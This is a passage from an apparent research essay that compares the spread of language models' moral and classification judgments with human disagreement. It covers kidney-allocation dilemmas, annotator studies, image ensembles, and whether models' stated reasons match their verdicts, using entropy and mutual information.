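In a comparison without a coin, the same study by Dickerson and colleagues gave each model 14 pairs of patients 60 times, at a temperature of one. Across all pairs, 17.3% of the human answers went against the majority. The corresponding share for eight models ranged from 0.2% for Llama-3.3-70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These shares imply that the average entropy per pair is between 0.35 and 0.66 bits for people and at most 0.33 bits for any of the models. Any ensemble of these models would therefore have less expected entropy than the human answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same pattern in Takemoto's study of self-driving car dilemmas, where the models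 had nearly deterministic preferences and people's were more graded.

The kidney study gives some reason to doubt that disagreement between models would make up for the lack of spread within them. In a separate set of scenarios, the models chose the same patient as most people when one patient was better in every respect. In scenarios designed to divide people, most models often favored the patient most people had rejected. For example, they gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time spent waiting. If most models share such a preference, their mutual information will be low on the questions a hospital might want to flag.

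Fine-tuning made the models somewhat more human-like. Dickerson and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested the models on other decisions by the same people. When a coin flip was allowed, accuracy rose from 41–46% to 56–66%. None of the models had been indecisive before training, and all were afterwards. But more than 60% of their indecisive answers were in cases where the person had decided without the coin, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen it.

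Those figures may make performance look worse than it is, because each test case is one person's single answer. If 30% of people flip a coin in some scenario, and a model does so in 30% of its runs, the model has the rate exactly right. But if the model's answers are independent of people's, 70% of its coin flips will still be matched with a person's definite choice, and it will miss 70% of people's coin flips. A fairer test would compare the rates of indecision in each scenario.

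*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) uses more than 250,000 judgments by nearly 700 annotators about whether texts express moral foundations, broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. It describes disagreement between annotators as aleatoric, but its statistical model assumes that every text has one true label and that each annotator has some rate of error. Like the learned weights on prompts, the model treats a divided group as noisy evidence for a single answer. More labels would reduce the uncertainty about that answer, which makes it epistemic by the usual definition.

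The study measured accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators and missed far fewer moral foundations than people did (19.4% against 52.7% on average). The study didn't test whether the models were more uncertain about texts that divided the annotators. Recognizing that a text appeals to loyalty is also a different task from judging whether an act was right.

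*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) compared expected entropy, its aleatoric term, with human disagreement about emotions in text. It combined approximate posterior sampling with training labels that record how annotators split. Across 23 emotion categories, average expected entropy correlated with the rate of disagreement at 0.49 to 0.56 on validation data and 0.34 to 0.42 on test data. This suggests that expected entropy can follow human disagreement when a model trains on labels that record it. But with so few categories, the confidence interval for the 0.49 correlation ran from 0.10 to 0.78. A category-level correlation also doesn't show that the model can identify which individual texts people disagree about.

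The most direct comparison of ensembles with human disagreement comes from image classification, so it is only an analogy for moral verdicts. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight networks on photographs of faces that people had labelled by emotion and on small pictures of animals and vehicles. The rank correlation between a single network's entropy and the entropy of the human labels was 0.42 to 0.55 for the faces and 0.24 to 0.35 for the animals and vehicles.

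| Images | Networks unanimous when people agreed | Networks unanimous when people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 93% | 78% |
| Faces | 81% | 46% |

Unanimity among the networks was therefore weak evidence that people would agree. The figures overstate the problem somewhat, because each image had about 50 votes and a single dissenting vote counted as human disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi attribute the mismatch to training on one label per image, which gives a network no information about how people's votes were divided. A language model has more information about disagreement because it learns from text in which people argue about morality. Its developer may then train it to give one considered answer, which would make it reflect that disagreement less.

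### The same verdict for different reasons

Mutual information can also be low when models disagree about reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral questions to people and language models and recorded their verdicts. For some types of question, they also recorded which moral principles each answer relied on, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another on 91% of verdicts. If each model always repeats its verdict, the mutual information averages only about 0.12 bits.

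Their stated principles overlapped much less. Overlap is the number of principles that two answers share, divided by the number of distinct principles in the two answers combined. For example, if one answer cites only harm and the other cites harm and respect, their overlap is one half.

| Type of question | Between the three models | Between people | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
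| Everyday right and wrong | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The last column pools these three models with four open ones. The three models gave more similar reasons than people did, but the study still shows that a shared verdict is weak evidence of shared reasons, for people as well as models. In one question, a driver refuses to pay a toll in cash "because I stole this car". Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models from different developers give systematically different weight to the moral foundations.

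We can extend the split to cover reasons as well as verdicts. By the chain rule,

I(verdict, reason; model) = I(verdict; model) + I(reason; model | verdict).

Suppose two models are certain that the nurse's lie was permissible. One always cites the comfort it gave, and the other always says that nobody had promised the man the truth. The first term on the right is zero and the second is one bit. The difference in reasons matters when the case changes. If the nurse had promised always to be honest with him, only the second model would have a reason to change its verdict. If it did, the mutual information between verdicts would rise from zero to one bit.

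Machidon and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict, so recording reasons is not enough. A stronger test is to change a fact that the reason cites and see whether the verdict changes. If the second model still called the lie permissible when the case included a promise, its verdict probably didn't depend on the absence of a promise.
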